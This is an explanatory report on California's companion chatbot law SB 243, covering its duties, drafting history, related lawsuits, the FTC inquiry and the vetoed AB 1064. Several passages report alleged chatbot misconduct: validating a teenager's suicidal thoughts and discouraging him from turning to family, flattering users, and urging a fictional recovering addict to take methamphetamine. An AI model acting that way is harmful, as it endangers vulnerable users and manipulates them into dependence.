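# California's Companion Chatbot Law (SB 243): What It Requires, How It Came About and How It Is Changing

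## Companion chatbots, earlier rules and the deaths behind the bill

California's Senate Bill 243 (SB 243) regulates companion chatbots, which are artificial intelligence (AI) systems that hold human-like conversations and can act as a friend, partner or confidant. State Senator Steve Padilla wrote the bill, Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 13 October 2025, and most of its duties began on 1 January 2026. Companies that offer these chatbots in California must tell users they are talking to software if users could otherwise mistake the chatbot for a person. They must also have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, and take extra steps for users they know to be under 18. Anyone injured by a violation can sue.

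SB 243 followed the death of a 14-year-old boy in Florida. The death of a 16-year-old in California became widely known while legislators were still voting on the bill. On 10 September 2026, California adopted SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, which replaces SB 243's rules for minors with a longer set.

### How a language model becomes a companion

A companion chatbot is built on a large language model, a program that has learned from huge amounts of text to produce a plausible continuation of whatever text it receives. The company adds most of what makes it a companion. The company, or often the user, writes a persona with a name, a history and a temperament, and the software feeds this description to the model along with the conversation so that the replies stay in character. The software may also save details from earlier conversations and include them in the model's input later, so a chatbot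 can ask on Tuesday about Monday's exam. Training and instructions also steer the replies toward a warm, curious and agreeable manner, which many people come back for.

Unlike a bot that tracks a parcel, companion chatbots often have names and personalities and keep up exchanges that can resemble real relationships, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* (2025). Lawyers suing OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, describe much the same features as defects. Their petition, attached to the Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), lists a memory that stockpiles intimate details, mannerisms that convey human empathy, flattery that mirrors the user's emotions, and availability at any hour. This is one side's description in a lawsuit, but people who have used such products will probably recognize the features.

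Some apps are made for companionship. Character.AI offers conversations with many invented characters, and Replika gives each user a single companion to shape. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are general assistants, but the same person may ask one of them for help with algebra and later for comfort. SB 243's definition depends on whether a system is capable of meeting a user's social needs, so the legal line between companion apps and general assistants is hard to draw.

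Estimates of how many young people use chatbots this way depend heavily on the question asked. The newest figures come from *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) by Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that studies children and media. It surveyed 1,204 children aged 9 to 17 in the United States between 18 and 26 March 2026. Of these children, 67% had used an AI chatbot, and the share was 77% among 16- and 17-year-olds. Of those who had used any kind of AI, 37% had discussed their feelings or personal problems with it, or roughly a third of everyone surveyed. Most of them did so only occasionally, since just 13% of AI users did it at least weekly.

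Asked whom they would turn to first about feelings or personal problems, 56% of children chose a trusted adult, 32% a friend and 5% a chatbot. Among children who often felt lonely, 14% chose a chatbot. Of the children who had talked to AI about their feelings, 39% said a chatbot had told them where to get mental health support, and 61% said that had never happened. This result bears directly on what SB 243 tries to do, but not all of those conversations called for a referral, so the 61% is not a failure rate.

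Pew Research Center's *How Teens Use and View AI* (2026) gives lower numbers for more personal uses. Pew surveyed teenagers aged 13 to 17 between 25 September and 9 October 2025, with a sample of 1,458 according to Engadget's *Nearly one-third of teens use AI chatbots daily*. Sixteen per cent had used chatbots for casual conversation. Twelve per cent had used them for emotional support or advice (Silberling, 2026, *About 12% of U.S. teens turn to AI for emotional support*).

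Common Sense Media's *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (2025), an earlier survey of 1,060 people aged 13 to 17, reports a much larger and often repeated figure of 72% of teenagers having used an AI companion. The survey counted Character.AI and Replika, as well as ChatGPT or Claude when a teenager used them as companions, and a single try was enough to be included in the 72%. Regular users, meaning those who used companions a few times a month or more, made up 52%. The gap between 72% and Pew's 16% probably has more to do with definitions than with any change in behaviour over a few months. Axios' *Teens flock to companion bots despite risks* (2025) reports that 80% of the companion users in the 2025 survey spent more time with real friends than with the software, and 67% found AI conversations less satisfying than human ones. A third (34%) had felt uncomfortable with something the bot had said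 or done.

None of these surveys can show whether the chatbots cause harm. In the 2026 data, 54% of children who used AI daily felt lonely at least some of the time, compared with 33% of those who used it less than monthly or never. Common Sense Media cautions that lonely children may seek out AI, or that something else may cause both the loneliness and the AI use. There is also evidence of benefit. The Future of Privacy Forum cites a Stanford study in which 3% of young adults who used a companion chatbot credited it with temporarily halting suicidal thoughts. That share is small and self-reported, but it is a reason to be careful about rules that would take the product away.

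### What SB 243 requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) places duties on the operator, the person or company that makes a companion chatbot platform available to a user in California. The operator must give clear notice that the chatbot is not human wherever a reasonable person would otherwise be misled. It must not let a chatbot engage with users unless it maintains a self-harm protocol, a procedure for preventing suicide and self-harm content and for giving users at risk a crisis referral, which is a notice pointing them to a suicide hotline, crisis text line or similar service. It must publish details of this protocol on its website. If the operator knows that a user is under 18 (a known minor), it must tell the user that the chatbot is AI, show a reminder to take a break at least every three hours, and take reasonable measures to prevent the chatbot from producing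 sexually explicit images or urging the minor to engage in sexual conduct. Every operator must also warn that companion chatbots may not suit some minors. From July 2027, operators must report each year on their crisis referrals and protocols to the Office of Suicide Prevention, a state health office.

The main dates run as follows:

- 30 January 2025: Padilla introduces the bill, as Digital Policy Alert's *Bill establishing obligations for companion chatbots used by minors* records.
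- 3 June 2025: the state Senate passes it.
- 10 and 11 September 2025: the Assembly passes an amended version and the Senate accepts the changes, by the record in LegiScan's *CA SB243* (2025).
- 13 October 2025: Newsom signs the bill.
- 1 January 2026: most duties begin, as the law firm Bass, Berry & Sims told its clients.
- 10 September 2026: Adam's Law (SB 1119) becomes the second California act on the subject.
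- 1 July 2027: the yearly reports begin.

Lawyers distinguish the day an act takes effect from a provision's operative date, the day that provision starts to bind. SB 243, for example, was in force throughout 2026, but operators did not have to submit reports that year.

The law is enforced through a private right of action, which lets an injured person sue without waiting for a public authority to act. The person must have suffered an injury in fact, meaning a real harm of their own, because of the violation, so spotting a missing notice is not enough. A successful claimant can get an injunction (a court order to do or stop doing something), reasonable legal fees, and the greater of their actual loss or $1,000 per violation. The $1,000 is a form of statutory damages, an amount the law fixes in advance and a defendant owes even if the proven loss is smaller.

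SB 243 places extra duties on operators who know that a user is a minor, but it does not require them to find out. Methods of finding out, from checking documents to estimating age from behaviour, are called age assurance. Preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, could affect every state rule on AI, because Congress could replace such rules with a national standard or with almost nothing.

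### The bot law of 2018 and New York's companion law

California already had a law against bots that pose as people. Senate Bill 1001, passed in 2018 and effective from July 2019, makes it unlawful to communicate online with a person in California through a bot with the intent to mislead them about its artificial identity. It applies only if whoever uses the bot also means to deceive the person about the content of the communication in order to encourage a purchase or sale or to influence a vote. Anyone who clearly discloses that the account is a bot is not liable. The law targeted fake accounts that promoted products and political messages on social media.

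Companion chatbots mostly fall outside every part of that test. People who download Replika generally know that it is software, so they aren't deceived about its identity, and a conversation about a bad day at school involves no sale or election. A company that hid a bot's nature to sell a subscription could still fall under the 2018 law. But SB 1001 addressed only deception. It contains no provisions on suicidal users or children, and it imposes no further duty once the bot has disclosed that it is a bot. People can become attached to a chatbot even when they know it is a machine, and legislators faced that situation in 2025.

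New York passed a companion chatbot law before California did, as part of a 2025 budget bill numbered S-3008C. It took effect in November 2025, about two months before SB 243. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the New York law requires companies that offer AI companions to make reasonable efforts to detect and address self-harm. They must also tell users that they are talking to AI at the start of each interaction and at least every three hours while it continues. California requires the three-hour reminder only for known minors. However, California's definition of a companion chatbot is slightly broader, because it omits New York's references to a chatbot's ability to retain a user's history and start conversations unprompted. New York's attorney general enforces the state's law.

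Skadden's *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (2025), a law firm's note, calls SB 243 the first comprehensive state law on companion chatbots. That claim depends on the word "comprehensive", because SB 243 was not the first to regulate companion chatbots, to require a notice that the chatbot is AI, or to require some response to self-harm. The Future of Privacy Forum more precisely describes it as the first such law with protections specifically for minors. Those protections are the part that Adam's Law removes and replaces.

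### Sewell Setzer III and *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI's developer, Character Technologies, along with its co-founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google. Her lawyers call it the country's first wrongful-death case of its kind against an AI company. SB 243 reached the California Senate three months after she sued.

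Garcia alleged that her son became addicted to the app, that his mental health declined sharply as he talked with its characters, and that he died less than a year after he started using it, according to Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product*. She sued for wrongful death (a claim that survivors bring over a death someone else caused), negligence, unfair trade practices and, most importantly for later cases, product liability. Under strict product liability, a maker is liable for injuries caused by a defective product even if the claimant cannot prove carelessness. Service providers are usually liable only if they were negligent. Whether strict liability applies therefore depends on whether an app that generates conversation counts as a product.

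Character Technologies asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that its chatbot is a service that produces ideas and expression protected by the First Amendment, which guarantees free speech. Judge Anne C. Conway let most of the claims go ahead on 21 May 2025. *In early ruling, federal judge defines Character.AI chatbot as product, not speech*, published the same day, slightly overstates the decision in its headline. Conway declined to hold at that early stage that the chatbot's output is speech, but she left the question open. She also treated Character.AI as a product only so far as the claims arise from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app", a passage quoted in Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*. On that reasoning, a family can sue over how a company built the app, but has a weaker case if it complains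 only about what a character said. Conway linked the two kinds of complaint by accepting, for the moment, that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged design defects.

Google and the founders also stayed in the case. The Tech Justice Law Project, which represented Garcia, stressed that the court found sufficient allegations that Google gave the app significant assistance and knew of its dangers. A judge ruling on a motion to dismiss takes the facts in the complaint as true and decides only whether they would support a claim. The parties settled in January 2026, before a trial, so the evidence was never tested in open court. No court has found that Character.AI caused Sewell Setzer's death, and the settlement is not such a finding either. Other plaintiffs can still cite the May 2025 ruling to support their arguments, but one federal trial judge's decision does not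 bind California's courts.

### Adam Raine and *Raine v. OpenAI*

The second case concerned a general-purpose assistant. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from Orange County, California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco on 26 August, when SB 243 had passed the Senate and was two weeks from its final votes. The suit came too late to have prompted Padilla's bill, but it changed the context for those votes because a Californian family was making claims about the most widely used chatbot in the world. Garcia's case had concerned a specialised app. Parents from these cases also testified before state legislatures and the US Senate.

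According to the Raines' complaint, Adam began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in the autumn of 2024 and gradually came to confide in it. The complaint alleges that over the following months the chatbot validated his suicidal thoughts, gave him harmful information and discouraged him from turning to his family. His parents argue that ChatGPT was a defective product because it was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), an article from the University of Minnesota's law journals, describes this as one of several attempts to apply existing legal doctrines to a new kind of harm.

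In its formal answer to the lawsuit in November 2025, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. It said that he had struggled with suicidal thoughts long before he used ChatGPT, that he had broken the terms of use, and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. On the day of the lawsuit, OpenAI had acknowledged in a public post that its safeguards work best in short exchanges and can weaken in long ones.

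The dispute over those referrals matters for SB 243 whoever is right about the cause. If OpenAI's count is accurate, notices of the general sort that the law requires were already appearing repeatedly in a case that ended in a death. A hotline number is easy to display and count, and it may well help some people, but it doesn't by itself change the rest of the conversation. The law also requires that the protocol aim to prevent the harmful content, but referrals are the only item that operators will have to report as a number.

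In an order dated 3 February 2026, the Superior Court of California coordinated *Raine* with 11 other suits against OpenAI from several counties, so that one judge would handle them all and avoid duplicate work and conflicting rulings. OpenAI supported coordination. Matthew Raine opposed it, as did First County Bank, the plaintiff in another of the suits. The order paused all 12 cases until a coordinating judge was in place. According to the National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026), the plaintiffs generally allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thinking and contributed to users' psychological decline.

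Most of the people at the centre of these cases were adults. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), a post on a law professors' blog, reproduces the ages from the petition, which discussed eight of the suits. Five of those suits involved the deaths of people aged 16, 17, 23, 26 and 48. SB 243's reminders and sexual-content rules would have covered at most the 16- and 17-year-olds, and only if OpenAI had known their ages. The self-harm protocol applies to users of any age.

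The group has since grown to 33 suits before Judge Ethan Schulman, according to a local news report, The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). OpenAI argues in these cases, as Character Technologies did in Florida, that its chatbot is a service, not a product. The cases were still pending when KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026) appeared on 1 December 2026, so the allegations about Adam Raine and the others are unproven.

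Eight state attorneys general also sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida did so in June (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). They mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims about safety, particularly to parents. They also cite the chatbot's flattery and imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI set out to make users dependent.

The Garcia and Raine cases rest on law much older than SB 243, which took effect after both deaths. The act's duties and remedies are cumulative, meaning they add to those under other law, so an operator that follows every rule in SB 243 can still be sued for negligence or defective design.

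### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency for consumer protection and competition, opened an inquiry into AI chatbots that act as companions on 11 September 2025, the same day the California Senate gave SB 243 its final vote. It sent orders to Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. The FTC asked how the companies test for and monitor harm to children and teenagers, make money from engagement, design and approve characters, and enforce their own age limits. It also asked what they do with the personal information users share in conversation.

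The agency acted under section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it demand information for a study without accusing anyone of breaking the law. The companies must answer, but the orders do not require them to change a product. Such studies can take years. The FTC sent orders under the same section to social media and video streaming companies in December 2020 and published the staff report in September 2024.

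## January to October 2025: how the bill was written, narrowed and signed

The bill Padilla introduced on 30 January 2025 was short and mostly about children. It would have stopped chatbot platforms from using unpredictable rewards to keep minors engaged, and required companies to undergo outside audits and report the number of suicidal minors to the state. It did not require a self-harm protocol or give anyone a right to sue. Legislators amended the bill five times before it passed. The first four amendments made it broader and mostly stricter. The fifth, on 4 September, removed several of the provisions that child-safety groups valued most.

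### How the bill grew between January and July

CalMatters' *SB 243* (2025), an entry in the news outlet's database of state legislation, reproduces every version of the bill. The January text defined a chatbot as a "user-created character" that could hold open-ended conversations and seemed to have its own personality. That definition fits Character.AI, where users write many of the characters, but it would not have covered a companion written by the company itself.

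The main rule in that text required operators to take reasonable steps to prevent a chatbot from rewarding a minor at unpredictable intervals or after an inconsistent number of actions, and from encouraging more use. Slot machines also pay out unpredictably, and people keep playing because the next try might win. The bill did not define a reward, but in a companion app it could plausibly be a sudden burst of affection.

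Operators also had to report four numbers each year to the Department of Health Care Services: how often they detected suicidal thoughts in minors, how often those minors later attempted suicide, how often they died by suicide, and how often a chatbot raised the subject. Companies would rarely have been able to learn the second and third numbers, and the first round of amendments deleted them. Even so, Common Sense Media (2025) endorsed the bill on 3 February, praising its limits on engagement tactics and its reporting rules.

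Amendments on 24 March added the self-harm protocol and the private right of action. Amendments four days later replaced the January definition with the one eventually enacted, which is based on whether a system can meet a user's social needs. The March changes also applied the reward ban and the suicide reporting requirement to all users, not just minors. The duty to remind users "periodically" that the chatbot was not human became a requirement to notify them at the start of every conversation and at least every three hours after that.

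LegiScan records the first four rounds as author's amendments, meaning Padilla offered them himself, so it is often hard to tell who suggested a change. But two changes can be traced to the staff of the Senate Judiciary Committee. In April they pointed out that the bill did not tell the health department what to do with the reports, and suggested finding another recipient and making the auditors independent. On 21 April Padilla amended the bill to send the reports to the Office of Suicide Prevention, which would have to publish the data. On 3 July he amended it to require independent auditors and a free public summary of their findings. The July text was the strictest version of the bill.

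### The supporters' case

Padilla argued that companion chatbots were "uniquely addictive", that children were especially vulnerable to them, and that the law was falling behind. At a press conference before the first hearing in April, he said children should not be "guinea pigs" for new products, according to Pluribus News' *Lawmakers address risks of companion chatbots*. He also thought legislators had waited too long to regulate social media and did not want them to repeat the mistake.

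Megan Garcia campaigned with him and testified at several hearings, including one in the Assembly on 8 July.

Padilla's office argued that her son's chatbot did not direct him to help when he told it he was struggling, and that the self-harm protocol was meant to fill that gap (*First-in-the-Nation AI Chatbot Safeguards Signed into Law*). After the Raine lawsuit became public in August, Padilla wrote to every member of the legislature about the case.

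The California branch of the American Academy of Pediatrics, which represents more than 5,000 doctors, focused on the reward ban. It argued that unpredictable rewards had long driven compulsive use of other digital products and that chatbots are unusually good at influencing behaviour. Common Sense Media worried that young people who confide in companion chatbots get less practice at handling conflict and other people's needs, because a chatbot is always available and tends to agree. The California State Association of Psychiatrists mainly wanted the data from the yearly reports.

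Committee staff added evidence about chatbots flattering users. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 243 (Padilla)* (2025) describes a research test in which a chatbot urged a fictional recovering addict to take methamphetamine to get through the work week. It also says that OpenAI withdrew part of a ChatGPT update after four days because the model had become too flattering. These cases show that chatbots can encourage dangerous choices, but not that a reminder every three hours would prevent this.

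### Objections from industry and civil liberties groups

TechNet, a trade association for technology companies, led the opposition with the California Chamber of Commerce and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA). They objected mainly to the definition of a companion chatbot. They asked whether a general assistant that runs a mock job interview is meeting a user's social needs, and whether one that can draw on earlier questions is sustaining a relationship. They argued that repeated notices were pointless for general assistants because few people mistake them for humans, and that the audits and reports would be expensive. They also warned that special rules for minors would push companies towards age verification, which is costly and intrudes on privacy.

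The coalition wanted the attorney general, not private claimants, to enforce the law. Otherwise, it argued, a company could be sued because a glitch delayed one reminder. Staff of the Assembly Judiciary Committee thought the bill already addressed this concern because it allowed only people who had suffered an injury in fact to sue, such as a user who has a mental health episode after a chatbot fails to provide a crisis referral.

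The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital civil liberties group, objected on free speech grounds. When a law regulates speech because of its content, courts usually apply strict scrutiny, under which the government must show a compelling purpose and use the least restrictive means of achieving it. EFF argued that three provisions would fail this test:

- The reward ban limited what adults could experience, without clear proof that chatbot addiction was serious enough to justify it.
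- The self-harm protocol served a compelling purpose, but the bill was too vague about what a sufficient protocol was.
- The warning that chatbots may not suit some minors assumed that every companion chatbot poses a risk to them.

Judiciary Committee staff were more concerned about the yearly reports. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they define and moderate categories such as hate speech. The staff thought a duty to count users' statements about suicide could face the same problem, although they noted that SB 243 required much less and served a clearer public interest. They expected the notice that a chatbot is AI to survive, since courts are more lenient toward laws that make companies disclose plain facts. Padilla told the committee he was interested in narrowing the reporting rule.

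### The amendments of 4 September

The last round came six days before the Assembly's vote. The new text is also the one that became law.

| Subject | Text of 3 July | Text of 4 September |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards and engagement | Reasonable steps to prevent unpredictable rewards and encouragement of more use | Deleted |
| Notice that the chatbot is AI | For every user, at the start and at least every three hours | For users generally, only where a reasonable person would be misled; for known minors, always, with a reminder at least every three hours |
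| Self-harm protocol | Must address suicidal thoughts that users express | Must aim to prevent suicide and self-harm content |
| Sexual content | No rule | Reasonable measures to protect known minors |
| Outside audits | Regular independent audits with a public summary | Deleted |
| Yearly report | How often the operator detected suicidal thoughts and how often a chatbot raised the subject | Number of crisis referrals and a description of protocols, from July 2027 |
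| Excluded bots | Customer service only | Also certain business and research tools, video-game bots and smart speakers |
| Right to sue | For people injured by a violation | Unchanged |

Much of this matches what the industry coalition had requested. The audits disappeared, as did the repeated notices for most adults, and because the extra duties toward minors depend on what the operator knows, companies did not have to start checking ages. The coalition did not get everything, however. General assistants can still fall within the definition, and injured people kept the right to sue. EFF's first target, the reward ban, was gone, but the protocol and the warning about minors stayed. The new report counts an operator's own crisis referrals instead of users' statements, which fits the Judiciary staff's concern about *X Corp.*

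*Inside the Lobbying Frenzy Over California's AI Companion Bills* (Lima-Strong, 2025) cites two people briefed on the talks who said that Padilla's side had also consulted the governor's office on the recent amendments. Padilla confirmed that the two sides had been working "very collaboratively". A governor can veto a bill, so his staff's views carry weight at this stage, but the public record does not show which deletions, if any, they requested.

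Some of the changes added protections that the July text lacked, including a rule on sexual content and reminders to take a break. The protocol also became more demanding on paper, because operators now had to address what the chatbot produces as well as respond to what a user says.

### Child-safety groups withdraw

Several groups thought these additions did not make up for the losses. In *SB 243*, a letter to Padilla dated 7 September, Sacha Haworth (2025) withdrew the support of Tech Oversight California, an advocacy group critical of large technology companies. Haworth objected to the weaker notices and sexual-content rules, the exemptions for video games and smart speakers, the loss of the audits, and the wait until July 2027 for the first reports. Haworth also warned that operators could easily ignore a duty that depended on actual knowledge of a user's age.

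That last criticism was well founded. Before September, the bill would have given every user the three-hour reminder, including a 13-year-old who had lied about their age. Under the final text, that child gets it only if the operator knows they are a minor. The complaint about video games was weaker, because the exemption covers only bots that are limited to the game and cannot discuss subjects such as mental health or sex.

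Common Sense Media and the California pediatricians also withdrew their support in the days before the final votes. The pediatricians feared that the bill would "mislead parents and users into believing they are safeguarded when they are not", and asked legislators to restore the audits. Mothers Against Media Addiction, a parents' group, dropped its support and blamed "dirty tricks" by technology companies. According to KFI AM 640's *Advocates Criticize Changes to AI Chatbot Safety Bill* (2025), Haworth called the bill "worse than doing nothing".

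That judgement is hard to accept in full. A weak law can give parents false confidence, and other states may copy it, but without SB 243 California would have had no self-harm protocol for companion chatbots. Padilla defended the bill on practical grounds, arguing that it would protect nobody unless it became law.

Garcia continued to support the bill, as did the psychiatrists and the Transparency Coalition, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI rules. Among its earlier opponents, CCIA ended up supporting it, according to CalMatters (2025), and the Chamber of Progress, a trade group funded by companies including Google, Apple and Amazon, called it workable. TechNet still had concerns. The American Innovators Network, a coalition of startups led by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and the startup incubator Y Combinator, asked Newsom to veto it, arguing that small companies could not easily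 absorb speculative lawsuits.

### The final votes and the signature

SB 243 passed its floor votes by wide margins. The Senate passed the earlier, stricter version by 28 votes to 5 in June. The Assembly approved the narrowed bill by 59 to 1 on 10 September, with 20 members not voting, and the Senate accepted the changes by 33 to 3 the next day. All seven listed sponsors were Democrats, but members of both parties voted for the bill.

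Some documents still reflected the earlier bill after it was narrowed. The Senate's final floor analysis, California Legislature's *SB 243* (2025), said the amendments "significantly narrow" the bill, but it included EFF's argument against the deleted reward ban and listed CCIA as an opponent. In a September summary, CCIA (2025) wrongly described the bill that had just passed as including a ban on addictive reward structures. Readers who rely on summaries from that autumn may therefore think SB 243 contains this ban.

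Newsom signed the bill on 13 October, citing "truly horrific and tragic examples" of young people harmed by unregulated technology. Garcia said a companion chatbot would no longer be able to talk to a child or vulnerable person about suicide, but the law does not guarantee that, because a self-harm protocol can fail.

### AB 1064, the rival bill

Most of the groups that left SB 243 put their effort into Assembly Bill 1064, the Leading Ethical AI Development (LEAD) for Kids Act. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan wrote it and Common Sense Media sponsored it. According to Axios' *California's next AI chatbots fight*, the original bill would have made developers classify their systems by potential harm to children, banned some uses of facial recognition and social scoring, and required a parent's written consent before a company trained a model on a child's personal information. Bauer-Kahan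 narrowed it to companion chatbots, partly because of the state's budget problems.

The final version barred operators from offering a companion chatbot to anyone under 18 unless it was "not foreseeably capable" of certain behaviour. California Legislature's *Governor's Veto* (2025) lists six kinds:

- encouraging self-harm, suicidal thoughts, violence, drug or alcohol use, or disordered eating;
- offering mental health therapy without a qualified professional's direct supervision, or discouraging the child from seeking help;
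- encouraging the child to harm others or break the law;
- engaging in erotic or sexually explicit interactions;
- putting validation of the child's beliefs or wishes ahead of factual accuracy or safety;
- putting engagement ahead of the other safeguards.

AB 1064 also handled age differently. Until 1 January 2027, it would have applied only to users the operator knew were children. After that, operators would have had to treat every user as a child unless they had reasonably determined otherwise. Children and their guardians could have sued for damages, and the attorney general could also have enforced the law (Mithani, 2025, *What Tech Bills California Governor Newsom Signed Or Vetoed in 2025*).

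SB 243 lets a company offer a companion chatbot to a 14-year-old if it meets the law's notice and protocol requirements, and the family can sue afterwards if something goes wrong. Under AB 1064, the company would have had to satisfy itself that the chatbot was safe before giving the child access. Doubts about safety would have been a reason to refuse access, and the company could not have relied on a warning instead.

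The opponents' coalition, led in this case by CCIA, argued that no general-purpose assistant could meet such a test. A model might give ordinary advice on healthy eating to a teenager without knowing that the teenager had an eating disorder, they said, and the operator would be liable. They found the rule on validating beliefs especially awkward, and gave the example of a seven-year-old who asks ChatGPT about Santa. They predicted that companies would respond by excluding everyone under 18.

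The strength of this objection depends on the word "foreseeably". A language model can produce so many different replies that a developer can make harmful ones rare but can hardly prove that they will never appear. If the test required such proof, the bill would have amounted to a ban. If it required only that serious testing had revealed no such tendency, a careful company might have met the conditions on self-harm and sexual content. The condition on validation would still have been difficult to meet. Supporters themselves had shown that ordinary assistants flatter their users, which suggests that many of those assistants would have failed it.

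Both sides lobbied hard over AB 1064. Lima-Strong found that the American Innovators Network had spent more than $50,000 in three months on digital ads about California politics, including more than two dozen against AB 1064. TechNet spent about $10,000 on ads opposing the bill. In the first half of 2025, TechNet and the Chamber of Progress each reported spending nearly $200,000 on lobbying across all their California bills, compared with just over $94,000 for Common Sense Media. Attorney General Rob Bonta backed AB 1064. Nearly 70 organisations had urged Newsom to sign it by 22 September, according to Common Sense Media's *AI Chatbot Bill on Gov. Newsom's Desk Receives New Wave of Support* (2025).

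### The veto and the supporters' answer

Padilla and Bauer-Kahan had supported each other's bills and hoped Newsom would sign both. He signed SB 243 and vetoed AB 1064 on the same day.

In his veto message, Newsom called the interactions that the bill targeted "abhorrent" and said he strongly supported its goal, but he objected that such broad restrictions might unintentionally lead to a total ban on minors' use of conversational AI. He argued that teenagers will live with the technology and need to learn how it works and how to check its output for bias and misinformation, which they cannot do if the law bars them from using it. He pointed to SB 243 as the protection already in place and promised to work with legislators on a further bill in 2026.

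The argument about education is stronger for general assistants than for apps that offer a simulated girlfriend. AB 1064's definition covered general assistants only if they simulated a sustained human-like relationship, so a company could in principle have offered teenagers a version that didn't. Bauer-Kahan similarly told Axios that the bill would still have allowed educational tools and other beneficial uses. The bill's text could not settle whether companies would have built separate versions or shut minors out.

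Bauer-Kahan said she was "sorely disappointed" that Newsom had sided with large technology companies over bereaved families (Lima-Strong, *Newsom Sides with Tech Lobby in AI Companion Standoff*, 2025). TechNet, whose members include Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, thanked him for the veto. Common Sense Media blamed a "multimillion-dollar pressure campaign" (*Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids' AI Safety Legislation*, 2025). The lobbying figures public in September were well below that, but they did not include the third quarter, when spending was probably highest.

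Common Sense Media said it would strengthen the bill that autumn and try to get it passed quickly in 2026. Bauer-Kahan was open to talks with the governor's office, but the office had not explained what kind of limit on minors' access Newsom would accept.

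## Which chatbots and companies the law covers

When Newsom vetoed AB 1064, he cited SB 243 as protection that California children would already have. The scope of that protection depends on the definitions in section 22601 of the Business and Professions Code, which have applied since 1 January 2026. Adam's Law leaves that section unchanged and uses its definition of a companion chatbot, as the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) shows. Neither law therefore covers a chatbot that falls outside that definition.

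### The definition, phrase by phrase

SB 243 defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that has a natural language interface, gives adaptive, human-like replies, and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs". The definition lists two ways of meeting those needs, "exhibiting anthropomorphic features" (seeming human) and "being able to sustain a relationship across multiple interactions".

In 2024, California defined an AI system for its AI laws as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs. A bot that leads customers through a fixed menu arguably falls outside this definition because it infers nothing. The same is probably true of ELIZA, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described as the first documented chatbot. Joseph Weizenbaum built it at MIT in 1966 to match patterns in what people typed and return scripted replies.

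A natural language interface lets people use ordinary language instead of buttons or code. Speech counts too, since otherwise the law would not need an exclusion for voice devices. Adaptive, human-like replies change with what the user writes and read as if a person could have written them. Every modern chatbot built on a large language model has both features, so the hard question is almost always whether it can meet social needs.

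The statute does not define "social needs." When TechNet's coalition asked whether a mock job interview would count, committee staff turned to psychologist Abraham Maslow's hierarchy of needs. In it, social needs concern belonging, which people usually find in friends, partners and family. The staff concluded that an interview tool offers limited social contact but does not replace a core relationship. This reading is sensible but may be narrower than the text, because people also meet some social needs through small talk. California courts can consult committee analyses when a statute is ambiguous, but the analyses cannot override its words.

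Lawyers disagree about whether a companion chatbot must be able to sustain a relationship or whether this is only one example of how it might meet social needs. *California Companion Chatbot Law Now in Effect*, a note by the law firm Perkins Coie, treats it as a requirement. So do Eichen and Leong (2026) in *Adam's Law*, who think a system must be able to recall a user's past interactions. The wording suggests it is only an example, because the phrase begins with "including", which normally introduces examples. The exclusion for voice devices also supports this reading. It covers only devices that do not sustain a relationship, and that condition would be pointless if such devices were already outside the definition. But legislatures often write unnecessary exclusions to reassure an industry, so this argument isn't decisive.

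The statute does not define "interaction" either. The three-hour reminder for known minors applies to "continuing companion chatbot interactions", which suggests an interaction is a whole session rather than a single message. To sustain a relationship across several sessions, a chatbot needs some way to carry information from one to the next.

### Why capability matters more than intent

The law firm ZwillGen's *California Takes the Lead on AI ‘Companion Chatbot’ Regulation* (2025) contrasts SB 243 with the European Union's AI Act, which applies based on a system's intended purpose. SB 243 applies to a chatbot that can meet social needs, even if nobody built it to. A company cannot avoid the law by calling its product a work tool or by telling users in the terms of service not to treat it as a friend. It would have to change what the product can do, for example by removing its memory and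 making it decline romantic role-play.

Unless an exclusion applies, a chatbot's purpose does not determine whether the law covers it, as Bass, Berry & Sims told clients. In section 22601, the word "designed" appears only in the definition of a video game. Several law firms nevertheless describe the law as if intent mattered. Skadden writes of systems "designed to provide" human-like social interactions, and Perkins Coie of chatbots "designed to engage users" in ways that can meet social or emotional needs. Davis Polk's *California and New York launch AI companion safety laws* (2025) refers to chatbots "designed to simulate human relationships". These phrases may just be summaries, but a company that relied on them could wrongly conclude that it has no duties.

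The text does not specify how much effort a user may need to bring out the capability. Committee staff cited a *New York Times* profile of a woman who told ChatGPT to play a neglectful boyfriend and then fell in love with it. Behaviour that ordinary instructions can produce is fairly described as something the product can do. It is less clear whether the law should count companionship that a user gets only by defeating the company's safeguards.

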